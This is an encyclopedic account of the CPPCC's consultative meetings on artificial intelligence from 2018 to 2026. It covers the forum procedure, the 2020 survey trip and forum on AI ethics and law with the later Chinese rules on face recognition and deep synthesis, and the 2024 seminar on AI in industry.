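# Consultative meetings on artificial intelligence held by the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, 2018 to 2026

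## How the consultative meetings work, and the first one on AI in April 2018

The National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. It advises the Communist Party and the government but cannot pass laws. Many times a year it brings some of its members together with ministry officials to discuss a single subject. It has held at least four of these consultative meetings on artificial intelligence, in April 2018, December 2020, April 2024 and July 2026. Most of the public record of these meetings consists of short reports in official media.

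### An advisory body under Party leadership

The CPPCC once did the work of a parliament. Its first plenary session, in September 1949, adopted a provisional constitution and elected the government of the new People's Republic. The National People's Congress took over lawmaking in 1954, and the CPPCC has only advised since then. Article 3 of the *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English version of the 2018 text, gives it three functions. The first is political consultation, before the authorities take a decision and while they carry it out. The second is "democratic oversight", which consists of comments, criticisms and suggestions about the work of state organs. The third is taking part in the deliberation of state affairs, mainly through surveys, reports and proposals. Nothing in the article obliges a ministry to accept the CPPCC's advice.

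The National Committee has about 2,100 members, who serve five-year terms. According to the CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), the current members come from 34 sectors, including the Communist Party, the eight smaller parties that accept its leadership, trade unions, science and technology, religious bodies, and invited figures from Hong Kong and Macao. People outside the Party must fill at least 60 percent of the seats on each new committee. The public does not elect any of the members. The Party's Organization Department nominates those who belong to the Party, its United Front Work Department nominates the others, and the National Committee's Standing Committee decides whom to admit. This process produces a well-educated group with considerable technical knowledge. China Daily's *CPPCC uses high-tech for consultation*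 (2019) counted 105 members of the two national academies of science and engineering on the committee.

"United front" is the Party's name for its work of winning over and guiding non-members, and the CPPCC is the highest-ranking body in that system. The Party's control of the CPPCC is formal and open. The CPPCC's chairman belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. The chairman, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general form the Chairperson's Council, which directs the CPPCC's regular work.

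### The biweekly forum, step by step

Three of the four AI meetings were biweekly forums, at which a small group of members discusses one subject with ministry officials. (English-language Chinese media also write "session" or "seminar", and call the members "political advisors".) According to the conference's own newspaper, the CPPCC Daily (人民政协报, 2017), leaders of the smaller parties asked in March 1950 for regular talks on current affairs, and the conference held 114 or 116 of them between then and July 1966, with two long breaks. The newspaper reported that these forums had too many reports, too little discussion and too many attendees, and did not keep to fixed dates. The eleven forums of 1957 and 1958 dealt only with political campaigns inside the smaller parties. The Cultural Revolution ended the series, and these faults were among the reasons the Party did not restart it immediately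 afterwards.

The CPPCC revived the forum on 22 October 2013, under then chairman Yu Zhengsheng, with narrower subjects and about 20 participants. By design, about 70 percent of them come from outside the Party. China Daily's *Consultative sessions promote understanding* (2016) counted 46 forums by early 2016, in which more than 900 members and experts had taken part.

*The CPPCC biweekly Consultation Forum in China* (Xuan, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the procedure. It excerpts a study by Tan Huosheng, a scholar at Tsinghua University, and Wu Zhihong, an editor at the CPPCC Daily, and covers forums up to January 2016. The CPPCC adopted new working rules in 2017, so some details may have changed before the first AI forum.

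Work on a forum begins the year before. The CPPCC's General Office collects possible subjects from its special committees, the smaller parties, the national business federation and individual members, and discusses them with the ministries concerned. The Chairperson's Council reviews the resulting annual plan, and the Party's Central Committee approves it. Some subjects come from the central leadership or the chairman instead of the plan, as they did for five of the 20 forums in 2014.

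A special committee then takes charge of each subject and sends members on a survey trip, usually covering one to five provinces, to gather material from local governments, companies and institutes. In September 2020, for example, two vice-chairmen led members through Anhui and Jiangsu for six days to study the ethics and law of AI, as China Daily's *Committee on Social and Legal Affairs explores AI-related ethical and legal issues* (2020) reported.

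Since 2015 members have picked the subjects they want to work on and sent in draft speeches, which the organisers use to choose speakers. The organisers add two or three experts from outside the CPPCC and about three senior officials, normally vice-ministers and sometimes ministers. They also look for speakers who disagree. China Daily reported that at a forum on nuclear energy, the physicist He Zuoxiu argued that China's technology was too immature and that the country should limit the number of plants, while the head of the China Institute of Atomic Energy wanted more.

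At each meeting, five scheduled speakers have eight minutes each, and about a dozen others follow with five minutes each. The officials reply during the open discussion that follows. At these lengths, the speeches take around 100 minutes of a meeting that lasts about three hours. Each ministry's reply is limited to five minutes, which protects the members' time but means that an official who has heard some seventeen speeches can answer only a few of their points in public.

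### Where the results go

Within three days the General Office and the special committee write up the opinions and suggestions as an "Information Special Report". At first only a few central leaders received it. Since March 2014, according to Xuan, it has gone to the whole central leadership, including the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and to the ministries concerned.

A leader may then write an instruction on the report, which puts the suggestion on the policy agenda, or the official who attended the forum may take the suggestion directly back to the ministry. Tan and Wu found that nearly every special report had drawn instructions from leaders, and that some had drawn more than ten. Their count does not distinguish firm orders from polite notes or show what the ministries did next.

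Both accounts cite injury insurance for construction workers as a success. Several ministries drafted guidance after a forum on the subject. Yu, who was construction minister from 1998 to 2001, told China Daily that the problem dated from those years and "was finally solved at the session". But Yu chaired the body that held the meeting, and the same article credits both the CPPCC and the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is hard to know how much the forum added.

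The Party has had written rules for this stage since 2022, when the Central Committee (中共中央) issued *中国共产党政治协商工作条例*, its regulations on political consultation. The regulations make the Party group inside each CPPCC committee responsible for compiling the results and sending the important ones to the Party committee at the same level. Under Article 24, important results "may" serve as a reference for decisions. Article 26 requires follow-up only if a Party or government leader has set explicit requirements for acting on a result. The leader's office must then check progress and send the CPPCC a copy of the outcome. The first two AI meetings were held before the regulations were issued, but the rules apply to those of 2024 and 2026.

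State television reports on a forum the same day, and the state news agency Xinhua and the People's Daily carry news items. The CPPCC Daily gives two pages to extracts from the speeches, and the CPPCC's website posts summaries and sometimes video, so the public can often find out what members said. The special report that the leadership reads afterwards and the instructions leaders write in its margin are usually not public, and the 2022 regulations do not require anyone to publish them.

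### Larger and remote meetings

The biweekly forum ranks fairly low among the CPPCC's meetings. Article 4 of the charter puts the annual plenary session first, followed by special meetings of the Standing Committee and special consultative sessions, and then the forums, as part of regular procedure.

Special consultative sessions are generally held twice a year. Each lasts a whole day, covers a major policy subject and draws more senior guests. Xinhua's *CPPCC National Committee members discuss refining, innovating social governance* (2025) described one in July 2025 with nearly 100 members, 22 speeches and an address by Chen Wenqing, a Politburo member who heads the Party's commission for political and legal affairs. None of the four documented AI meetings was a special consultative session.

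The remote seminar, a newer format, links several cities by video, and members elsewhere follow and comment through a mobile app. CGTN's *Internet + CPPCC* (2020) dates the practice to October 2018. At the session of 17 December 2018, on packaging waste from parcel deliveries, speakers in four places took turns over three hours, and one member used a phone to show a university's parcel centre live. China Daily reported that 1,090 members had logged on an hour before the start and that 221 participants sent more than 780 messages during the meeting. A remote seminar therefore reaches far more members than a forum does, although few of them speak (fifteen did at this session). Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024) covers an AI meeting held in this format.

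### How much influence the CPPCC has

In *在庆祝中国人民政治协商会议成立 75 周年大会上的讲话*, a speech for the CPPCC's 75th anniversary, China's leader Xi Jinping (习, 2024) called the system a scientific and effective arrangement with a unique value in the history of political institutions. The CPPCC National Committee says consultation should build consensus, which it defines as including both "the acceptance of the Party's propositions by other political parties and organizations" and the Party's adoption of their suggestions into policy. Influence is meant to run in both directions, though the official text lists the Party's influence on other groups first.

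Analysts outside the system tend to stress that downward direction. Peter Mattis, who studies the Party's political work, describes the CPPCC as a place where officials, business people, academics and soldiers meet, and where the Party develops its messages and spreads them among people who shape opinion. The political scientist Yan Xiaojun argued in 2011 that seats on local consultative conferences help the Party bring new social and economic elites into the system, and so stay in power. On either view, a meeting can be useful to the Party even if it changes no policy.

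Chinese scholars are more favourable, but they also report problems. Tan and Wu concluded that the biweekly forum links consultation effectively with decision-making. Wu works for the CPPCC's own newspaper. In *以协商实现治理*, Chen and Zhao (陈, 赵, 2021) studied proposals that the Shanghai CPPCC had posted on its website between 2012 and 2020. They found that proposals can collect public opinion and supply well-aimed policy ideas, but that quality varied a lot between subjects and did not keep pace with quantity. Their evidence covers written proposals in one city, so it is only loosely relevant to national forums. At a Shanghai seminar in 2024, Tan, this time with Song and other colleagues (谈, 宋, 2024), observed that China's seven official channels of consultation, including the CPPCC, had developed unevenly and did not yet fit together closely.

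The discussion can still have substance. When the government revived its plans for the Three Gorges Dam early in the reform era, the CPPCC became a centre of opposition and convened expert panels that recommended delay, but the government built the dam anyway. This suggests that members can offer real expertise, and sometimes real disagreement, on subjects the Party has approved, but that they don't make the decision.

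### The forum of 20 April 2018

The 13th National Committee began its five-year term in March 2018 with a new chairman, Wang Yang. It chose AI for its first biweekly forum, which met on 20 April. China's government had published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan the year before.

Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks for improvements to consultation sessions* (2018) has only one sentence on AI out of four. Members discussed China's AI strategy and the development of the industry with officials from bodies including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The other three sentences are about the forum itself. Wang, who presided, called it an important platform for regular exchange between members and central departments, and asked for better quality and efficiency.

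The Xinhua item doesn't name any of the members who spoke, report an official's reply or mention risks. These omissions are weak evidence about the discussion itself, since official media often publish much less in English than in Chinese. The place to look for individual speeches would be the usual extracts in the CPPCC Daily. The item does show that Xinhua chose to frame the meeting for foreign readers around strategy and industry.

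At a news conference on 2 March 2019, the CPPCC's spokesman, Guo Weimin, said that experts, scholars and business leaders had worked with members on in-depth research for the forum and offered suggestions (Fan, 2019, *Highlights of the CPPCC National Committee news conference*). He said the CPPCC would keep promoting the integration of AI with the "real economy", meaning industry and services as opposed to finance. He did not name any recommendation from the forum or any policy that had followed from it.

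Li Yanhong, a CPPCC member and the head of the internet company Baidu, spoke about AI at the CPPCC's plenary session on 10 March 2019. China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019) reported that he described AI as a national strategy and a driving force of a new technological revolution. He made these remarks at a separate event, so they are not a record of the April 2018 forum.

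On 31 October 2018, a little over six months after the forum and before Guo's news conference, the Politburo held a study session on AI and heard a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. Such sessions inform the Party's leaders and signal priorities to lower officials. Xinhua's Chinese report on the session, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is far more detailed than anything Xinhua published in English on the forum. Most of Xi's speech was about basic research, control over core technologies, and the use of AI in industry and public services. Xi also called for work to analyse and prevent potential risks, for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", and for research on legal, ethical and social questions that would lead to new rules.

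Xinhua's report does not mention the CPPCC forum. Leaders could have read the special report from April by then, but the public record does not show whether they did, and the 2017 plan had already made AI a priority for both bodies. The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

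## The December 2020 forum on AI ethics and law

The next AI forum on record, on 23 December 2020, was about AI's risks and the laws that should address them. The CPPCC's Committee on Social and Legal Affairs had run a survey trip to Anhui and Jiangsu on the same subject that September. Published accounts of the trip don't mention the forum, but the shared subject and the CPPCC's usual procedure make it very likely that the trip was preparation for it. The trip is better documented than the forum.

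### The survey trip to Anhui and Jiangsu

Chen Xiaoguang and Wang Yongqing, both vice-chairmen of the National Committee, led the trip from 13 to 18 September. The group spent the last four days in Jiangsu, where members met more than 100 entrepreneurs, researchers and scholars from 19 companies and from universities and institutes in Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi, according to China Daily's *Wang Yongqing leads survey team on AI-related legal, ethical issues in Jiangsu* (2020). Wang asked for a balance between innovation and risk management, and told a task force to assess the ethical and legal risks and suggest ways to prevent them. Chen made another visit in Beijing on 15 October, which the CPPCC National Committee recorded in a one-line notice.

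China Daily published a longer account of the trip that October. The members' remarks below were made on the trip, not at the forum, and come from that account unless another source is named.

Tan Jianfeng, a CPPCC member who works in network security, made the most technical argument. He opposed systems that check a person's identity by biometric data alone, such as a face scan. He said nobody can guarantee that others won't abuse the data, and that an attack on a central database could harm society as a whole. He also opposed keeping biometric data in the cloud, since no cloud platform offers "100 percent" security. His underlying reason, given in a later proposal that Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报, 2022) covered, was that biometric data is unique and its owner cannot change it after a theft.

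Tan's later proposals are hard to reconcile with this. In March 2021, according to a Xinhua article in Chongqing Daily (重庆日报, 2021), he argued that where someone must collect such data, the state should do it. A year later he proposed a national "data bank" under a special state agency, arguing that companies' defences vary in quality and that the several regulators who share enforcement don't do it properly. These are reasons to take the data away from companies, but they don't remove the danger he had described on the trip, because a national data bank would also be a central database and a very attractive target for attackers.

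Chen Zhimin, a deputy chairman of the committee, was more concerned with ownership. He called it "horrible" that people were selling large amounts of data illegally. In his view, the state has sovereignty over unique data such as faces and companies may use the data, but in practice whoever collects it monopolises it. Another member, Wang Pengfei, agreed that companies should not decide key data questions alone.

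Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, also thought the law on ownership was unclear, but he objected because this held the industry back. He said legal scholars had ignored the fact that data was now a factor of production, an economic input like land or labour. He wanted companies to have incentives matched to the type of risk, as long as the data stayed secure. His position leads towards firmer rights for companies, whereas Chen's leads towards state control. In the reports, neither of them proposed that people should own the data taken from their own faces.

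The members also visited car makers and watched demonstrations of automated driving. They worried that as people rely on AI to help them make decisions, machines may start making the decisions without anyone noticing. After a crash, the designer, producer, distributor and user of the system could all be liable, and the complexity of the technology makes it hard to determine who is responsible. The members treated this as an open legal problem, and China Daily's account doesn't include a proposal for dividing the liability.

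### Self-regulation or legislation

Several people on the trip hoped the companies would regulate themselves. Zhang Dafang, a member of the CPPCC's Standing Committee, thought it was good for them to set up ethics committees. Zhao Zhiyun, who directed an AI research centre at the Ministry of Science and Technology, thought legislation should set only basic, broad criteria and that the industry badly lacked self-discipline. She said companies were busy staking out territory, so the government should encourage the good ones, press the others to improve, and set boundaries and standards.

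Her diagnosis is also an argument against relying on companies to discipline themselves. If companies behave badly because they are racing for territory, their ethics committees are under the same pressure. Zhao's own remedy gave the government a large role.

Wei Qingsong, another CPPCC member, instead advised caution about any comprehensive law on AI. He wanted lawmakers to think carefully about the boundary between public and private rights, and said rigid laws introduced too early would stifle innovation. Lyu Zhongmei, a vice-chairwoman of the committee, thought China should already be making rules on data security and privacy.

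Wei objected to a single early law covering all of AI, and Lyu asked for rules on two existing problems. A government could satisfy both by regulating one problem at a time, which is roughly what China later did.

### The assumption that AI was still "weak"

The members agreed that existing machines could complete assigned tasks but had no autonomy and only extended human abilities. A speaker whom China Daily identifies only as "Chen" (Chen Xiaoguang and Chen Zhimin were both on the trip) called it a basic premise that "we are still in a weak AI era". iFlytek, an AI company based in Anhui, said in undated comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization that weak AI mainly follows the rules of the people who control it and produces results by learning from existing data. It said strong AI would be able to innovate and might even control other AI systems.

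This premise shaped the agenda. If AI only does what people tell it to do, then every harm can be traced to a person or company that misused data or built a faulty product, and the main legal issues are privacy, ownership and liability. The premise leaves out the possibility that a system pursues its task in ways nobody asked for, or that people lose control of it. It also gives little reason to consider general-purpose models, which one developer builds and thousands of others put to different uses.

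The premise was probably close to right for the products the members saw in Suzhou and Wuxi, but it is hard to reconcile with their own worry about driving systems that make decisions unnoticed. OpenAI had also described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without specific training for each, in May 2020. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba later wrote, in an undated draft paper, that large language models marked a leap from weak AI towards strong AI. In March 2026 Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, told a Beijing conference that people must prevent AI from ever gaining the ability to escape human control (China Development Research Foundation, 2026). The accounts of the 2020 trip contain nothing similar.

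### The meeting of 23 December 2020

Wang Yang presided over the meeting, the 45th biweekly forum of the 13th National Committee. The fullest public account, Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020), is only a few paragraphs long. Eleven members spoke, and nearly 60 others commented through an online platform, a feature adopted from the remote seminar.

Xinhua did not name any of the eleven speakers or any official who attended, and it reported no reply from a ministry. Tan, Shen and Wei are plausible speakers, given their part in the trip, but nothing in the report confirms that any of them spoke.

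Wang Yang wanted China to use AI to build its strength in science. He asked members to look at the ethical and legal issues from a "dialectical, historical and comprehensive perspective", which in Party language usually means weighing benefits against harms and allowing for the country's stage of development. He also called for work towards a framework for managing AI that suits China's conditions and protects people's interests and national security.

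Xi had already used nearly the same words as that last phrase in his October 2018 speech to the Politburo, in a passage that *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* quotes. He had also asked in that speech for research on AI's legal and ethical questions, so the CPPCC was working on a subject that the Party's leader had already set.

Xinhua summarised the members' suggestions without attributing them to individual members. Members wanted laws on face recognition, speech synthesis and autonomous driving, more research on data property rights, and stronger duties on companies to protect personal information and privacy. They also wanted China to promote international cooperation on universal ethical rules for AI.

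Most of these subjects had come up on the trip, though speech synthesis and international rules do not appear in the published accounts of it. Wei's warning about early legislation is missing from Xinhua's short summary of the forum. Either nobody repeated the warning there or Xinhua left it out.

The next day, an online reading club of the CPPCC National Committee held its own symposium on AI, where Vice-Chairman Wan Gang spoke. The National Committee listed the symposium as a separate event, so remarks made there are not part of the forum.

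### What happened to the proposals

Chinese authorities have since issued rules or policy on every subject in Xinhua's summary, but there is little evidence that the forum led to them. The main national texts don't mention it, and the report that goes to the leadership after each forum is not public. Much of the work had started before the forum. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the government's 2017 AI plan promised an initial system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. The forum may have added detail or urgency, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

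The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes biometric data, including facial data, as sensitive. An organisation may handle such data only for a specific purpose, when necessary and with strict safeguards. If it relies on consent, it must ask for that consent separately. Cameras that identify people in public places must serve public security and be clearly signposted. The law's first draft, published in October 2020, two months before the forum, already listed biometric data as sensitive.

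More detailed rules took effect on 1 June 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security brought in their measures on face recognition. Where another method would serve the same purpose, an organisation may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone. Face data must stay on the recognition device and may not go out over the internet, unless the law provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent. These two rules are strikingly close to what Tan had argued on the trip. (The measures do not cover research and the training of algorithms.)

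But Tan was one of many people pressing for this. In November 2020 a court in Hangzhou had ruled against a wildlife park that switched its season-ticket holders to face scans. Biometric Update's *Chinese lawmakers consider more facial recognition restrictions* described a proposal by the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the smaller parties, to crack down on illegally installed systems, and noted that some cities had already imposed limits. Because so many people were asking for the same thing, a close match in wording is weak evidence that any one of them had influence.

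Wang Xiaochuan, a CPPCC member who ran the search company Sogou, had raised the issue of speech synthesis before the trip. In China Daily's *Business leaders make suggestions for this year's two sessions* (2020), he warned that people were using AI synthesis to commit fraud and violate others' rights to their image and reputation. The Civil Code, adopted that month, prohibits using technology to forge someone's likeness and gives voices similar protection.

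National rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023. A service that lets users edit people's faces or voices must prompt users to inform those people and get their separate consent. Synthetic speech or faces that could mislead the public must carry a visible label. Broader labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

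The members in 2020 had asked for laws and mostly got departmental regulations, which can bind service providers but cannot create new crimes. Some business leaders were still asking for laws in 2025. Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi and a member of the national legislature, called that March for a separate law on face swaps and voice imitation, with clear limits on their use, better rules of evidence and heavier criminal penalties (Science and Technology Daily, 2025). A speaker from the appliance maker Midea also called for better laws against AI-made fake content, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025).

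In autonomous driving, the authorities moved faster on data than on liability. In March 2021 Tan asked for legislation on the data that connected cars collect. The same month, China Trade News (2021) covered a proposal by the China Association for Promoting Democracy, another of the smaller parties. The party complained that the data companies gather for AI often becomes their private property, and gave smart driving as an example. That August, five government departments issued trial rules on car data that encourage manufacturers to process data inside the vehicle and leave collection off by default.

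On liability, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in March 2021. Under the draft, the authorities should determine the responsibility of the driver and of the system's developer after an accident, but it did not specify how to divide it. The draft had not become law by the end of 2025. Under a rule Shenzhen adopted in 2022, if a fully self-driving car with no driver is at fault, the owner or manager pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. Victims therefore don't have to work out which designer or producer was responsible, a problem that had worried the members, but the rule applies only in Shenzhen. China Daily's *AI expected to accelerate self-driving tech* (2025) reported that lawmakers and political advisers were still calling for more work as self-driving cars approached mass production.

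In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document on data property rights that mostly leaves open who owns data. It separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to run a business with the resulting products. Different parties can have different rights over the same data. This is closer to Shen's wish for usable commercial rights than to Chen Zhimin's claim of state sovereignty over faces, although personal data remains subject to the privacy law. The document is a policy, not a statute, so courts can't apply it as they would a property law.

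**Duties of companies.** The Personal Information Protection Law sets fines for serious violations of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. The largest platforms must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they handle personal data. At a forum in Anhui in September 2022, after the law had taken effect, the computer scientist Shan Shiguang pointed out that AI services improve by learning more about their users, which also exposes more of users' private lives. China Daily's *Privacy safeguards urged for AI tech* (2022) reported that experts and officials at the forum wanted developers to take stronger measures.

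Rules on AI ethics have been softer. A government-appointed expert committee issued ethical norms in September 2021, with six basic requirements, including privacy and human control, and 18 specific ones. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) specifies neither enforcement nor punishments, according to the introduction by its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry's Chinese text presents the norms as carrying out the 2017 AI plan and a set of governance principles that came before the forum.

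In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put measures on AI ethics out for comment, which included the ethics committees Zhang had favoured. According to Xinmin Evening News (2025), organisations working on AI should set up a committee of experts in technology, ethics and law if they have the means. Reviewers would also check that developers keep logs detailed enough to trace a fault to a particular stage and a responsible person. Such logs would help with the liability problem the members had encountered at the car makers, since a court can't assign blame without knowing which part of a system failed.

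Zhao's complaint about weak self-discipline has held up fairly well. In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, Liu and Yang (刘, 杨, 2025) analysed Chinese plans, laws, standards and statements of principle on AI from 2017 to 2024. They found that binding law dominated and softer constraints were insufficient, and recommended using the two together.

Wei's caution about a comprehensive law also matches what happened, at least at national level and for several years. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) covers AI as a whole, but it is a local measure meant mainly to help the industry grow. In 2026, members were again discussing a national AI law. *中國人工智能立法*, an essay published that year in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century (二十一世紀), makes a more detailed version of Wei's 2020 argument. It criticises calls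 for early, strict and all-round regulation for ignoring differences between stages of the technology, levels of capability and settings of use.

**International ethical rules.** China and the other UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, and China put forward its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative calls for a governance framework and standards with broad consensus (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Under the initiative, companies offering AI abroad must also respect the host country's sovereignty and accept its laws. In July 2026, Xi gave a keynote speech in Shanghai on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance (习, 2026). The members in 2020 had asked for universal rules, but the initiative's stress on sovereignty leaves each government considerable room to interpret them at home.

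## The April 2024 remote seminar on AI in industry, and the survey trips of 2024 and 2025

The CPPCC's next consultative meeting on AI, held on 26 April 2024, was about how industry could use more AI. Since 2020, when members had agreed that AI was "weak", OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies had followed with many large language models of their own, and the government had brought in rules for public generative AI services in August 2023. The CPPCC also had a new National Committee, the 14th, and a new chairman, Wang Huning, who had long been the Party's leading theorist.

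The exact subject was applying AI more deeply in "multiple scenarios" to help modern industries develop. In Chinese policy writing, a scenario is a concrete setting where a technology does a job, such as checking parts on an assembly line or reading scans in a hospital.

### Preparation in Anhui and Beijing

Zhu Yongxin, a vice-chairman of the National Committee, led a survey trip to Anhui from 26 to 29 March 2024. The trip was almost certainly preparation for the seminar, which took place four weeks later and had an almost identically worded theme. Zhu is also a senior leader of the China Association for Promoting Democracy, the smaller party that complained in 2021 about companies treating data as their private property.

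The CPPCC (2024) named four of the companies the team visited: iFlytek (speech technology), Leinao ("brain-like" AI), Zepp Health (wearable health devices) and Easpeed Technology (aerial imaging). The team wanted stronger leadership and better planning of the AI sector, priority for fundamental theory, interdisciplinary research and more trained people. It also called for a "safe and convenient intelligent society". It is unclear from the CPPCC's account whether "safe" referred to AI systems or to public safety, which AI is supposed to improve.

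Wang Yong, another vice-chairman, took a team to iFlytek's Beijing head office and Huawei's Beijing research institute on 2 April. He once ran the agency that supervises China's centrally owned state companies, and his team stressed cooperation between state-owned and private firms. It also wanted each region to develop in a way that suited local conditions, and research, industry, capital and talent to be more closely linked. The CPPCC (2024) added that it would build platforms to help companies coordinate and solve problems. That would make it a go-between for business as well as an adviser to the government.

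The CPPCC did not connect Wang Yong's visit to the seminar. The date and subject make a connection likely, but the case is weaker than for Anhui.

CPPCC teams thus went to iFlytek twice in about a week, and every organisation named in the two accounts was a technology company. These companies know a lot about what stops factories and hospitals from adopting AI. They are less useful sources on what happens to people whom AI systems harm or replace, and they have an interest in more orders and public support. Members also relied on companies during their 2020 trip, but the published accounts of that trip include law scholars.

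### "New quality productive forces"

The stated purpose of Wang Yong's visit was to develop "new quality productive forces", a phrase that Xi introduced in September 2023 and that officials soon used widely. In Marxist economics, a society's productive forces are its workers, their tools and the materials they work on. In a 2024 commentary, Liu Huchen explained that the "new quality" kind come from revolutionary advances in technology, new ways of combining labour, capital and other inputs, and deep industrial upgrading. They should raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

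Liu fitted AI into each part of the Marxist scheme. AI helps workers by drafting text, pictures, video and code. It adds software to the physical tools of production, and it makes data one of the materials people work on. *"Artificial Intelligence +" Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (2024) argues more simply that AI raises efficiency, cuts costs and creates new kinds of value. It also notes that "AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2024. The government had therefore adopted the seminar's main idea a month before the members discussed it.

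The phrase can cover very different technologies. That March, Zhu Songchun, a CPPCC member who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In China Daily's *What CPPCC members say* (2024), he called AGI a typical example of the new productive forces and a key battlefield in global technological competition. He wanted China to train more talent and find its own technical path to the "safe development of AGI". China Daily published these remarks on 11 March, the day after the annual plenary session closed. No public record indicates that he spoke at the seminar.

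### The seminar of 26 April 2024

Wang Huning presided in Beijing, and members and outside experts spoke by video link. The seminar seems to have taken the usual slot of a biweekly forum. The CPPCC's list of its chairman's engagements shows forums on the business environment on 29 March and on food security on 12 April, both Fridays, and the AI seminar came two weeks after the second.

Wang presented AI almost entirely as a source of productivity. According to Xinhua, he said that since the Party congress of 2012 the central leadership had regarded AI as a way to make leaps in science and technology, upgrade industry and raise overall productivity. He credited this approach with breakthroughs in Chinese AI and its wider use in industry. He dated the approach to the year Xi became leader, five years before the national AI plan.

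He then asked members to follow AI's development in China and to do deeper research on questions such as how to promote basic AI research and "original innovation". In Chinese policy writing, original innovation usually means discovering something new at home rather than improving on a technology that someone else invented. The Anhui team had asked a month earlier for fundamental theory to get priority, so the chairman's request may partly reflect the team's findings. But China's leaders had been asking for more basic research in AI since at least Xi's Politburo speech of 2018.

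According to Xinhua's one-sentence summary, members wanted more research and independent technological innovation, which in practice means less reliance on foreign technology. They also wanted China to try AI in many settings, develop "vertical and industrial large models", and promote AI's integration through "high-level large-scale applications".

A vertical model is one built or adapted for a single field, such as steelmaking or medicine, using that field's own data. It can be smaller and cheaper to run than a general model, and a country with a lot of manufacturing has plenty of data to train it on. A company that makes one by adapting a general model still depends on that model's developer, which may be why the members put independent technology and vertical models in the same list.

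The proposals set a general direction but include very little that a ministry could act on. Xinhua did not report which industries should come first, who would pay, or how a factory could share its data with a model developer without revealing its secrets. Basic research and mass application also compete for money and skilled people, and the summary does not rank them. Since these aims were all close to existing policy, readers can't tell from the published record what the members added.

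### The absence of safety from the report

Xinhua's English report mentions no risks, safeguards, laws or regulators. It also names no speaker except Wang and no ministry.

Xinhua's report is only a few paragraphs long, so someone could easily have raised fraud, faulty products or job losses without Xinhua mentioning it. A fuller Chinese account of the speeches could show whether anyone did.

But short English reports do sometimes mention risks. Xinhua's item on the 2020 forum was about as brief and still listed the members' requests for new laws, and the CPPCC (2026) named three government departments and mentioned risk monitoring in its English report on the July 2026 forum. Safety was most likely a minor theme at most in the 2024 meeting, which was about industrial use. Still, at least one of the members, Zhu Songchun, had spoken publicly about safety the month before, so it would be wrong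 to conclude that they had no worries about AI.

### The leadership's visit to the Institute of Automation

On 26 March 2025 the CPPCC's top leaders visited the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main scientific research organisation, to see its AI research. Wang Huning and ten vice-chairpersons, including Wang Yong and the Politburo member Shi Taifeng, heard a briefing on the institute's latest work and toured its exhibition hall and humanoid robot research centre. They then held a discussion with CPPCC members and representatives of the academy and the institute.

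The CPPCC (2025) reported the discussion as shared views, without attributing them to individuals. Participants praised the progress made since 2012 and wanted the CPPCC to study AI development in depth and offer suggestions. They also asked members from science, technology and business to "accelerate fundamental research and original innovation in AI".

Wang had used nearly the same words at the seminar to ask members to study how to promote such research. Now the leadership wanted the scientists and business people among them to do it themselves. The request is reasonable for a body with so many scientists and company founders, but it makes their position as advisers more awkward. A member who runs an AI laboratory or company is advising the government on a field whose growth the CPPCC has asked that member to speed up.

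### Zhu Yongxin's trip to Hangzhou

Two weeks later, from 11 to 13 April, Zhu Yongxin led a team from the CPPCC's Committee on Education, Science, Health and Sports to Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. The team visited the "Six Little Dragons", six young technology companies that had made the city famous that winter. The best known was DeepSeek, whose R1 language model had drawn worldwide attention in January. Unitree Robotics and Deep Robotics make robots, BrainCo works on devices that link the brain to machines, Manycore Tech makes design software, and Game Science develops video games.

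The team also visited hospitals, car makers and other high-tech firms to see AI in use, and talked with company executives and officials from "relevant government departments", which CPPCC's *Zhu Yongxin leads Zhejiang survey on AI development* (2025) does not name. They discussed how AI in Zhejiang served four national priorities: the frontier of world science, the economy, the country's major needs, and people's health and safety.

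The team's recommendations were mostly about turning advances in AI into practical productivity by tying them more closely to China's national priorities. It called for a good business environment, a leading role for companies in innovation, and further progress with AI Plus. It also said the CPPCC should help with "key issues and challenges in the AI field", but the published account doesn't identify any of them.

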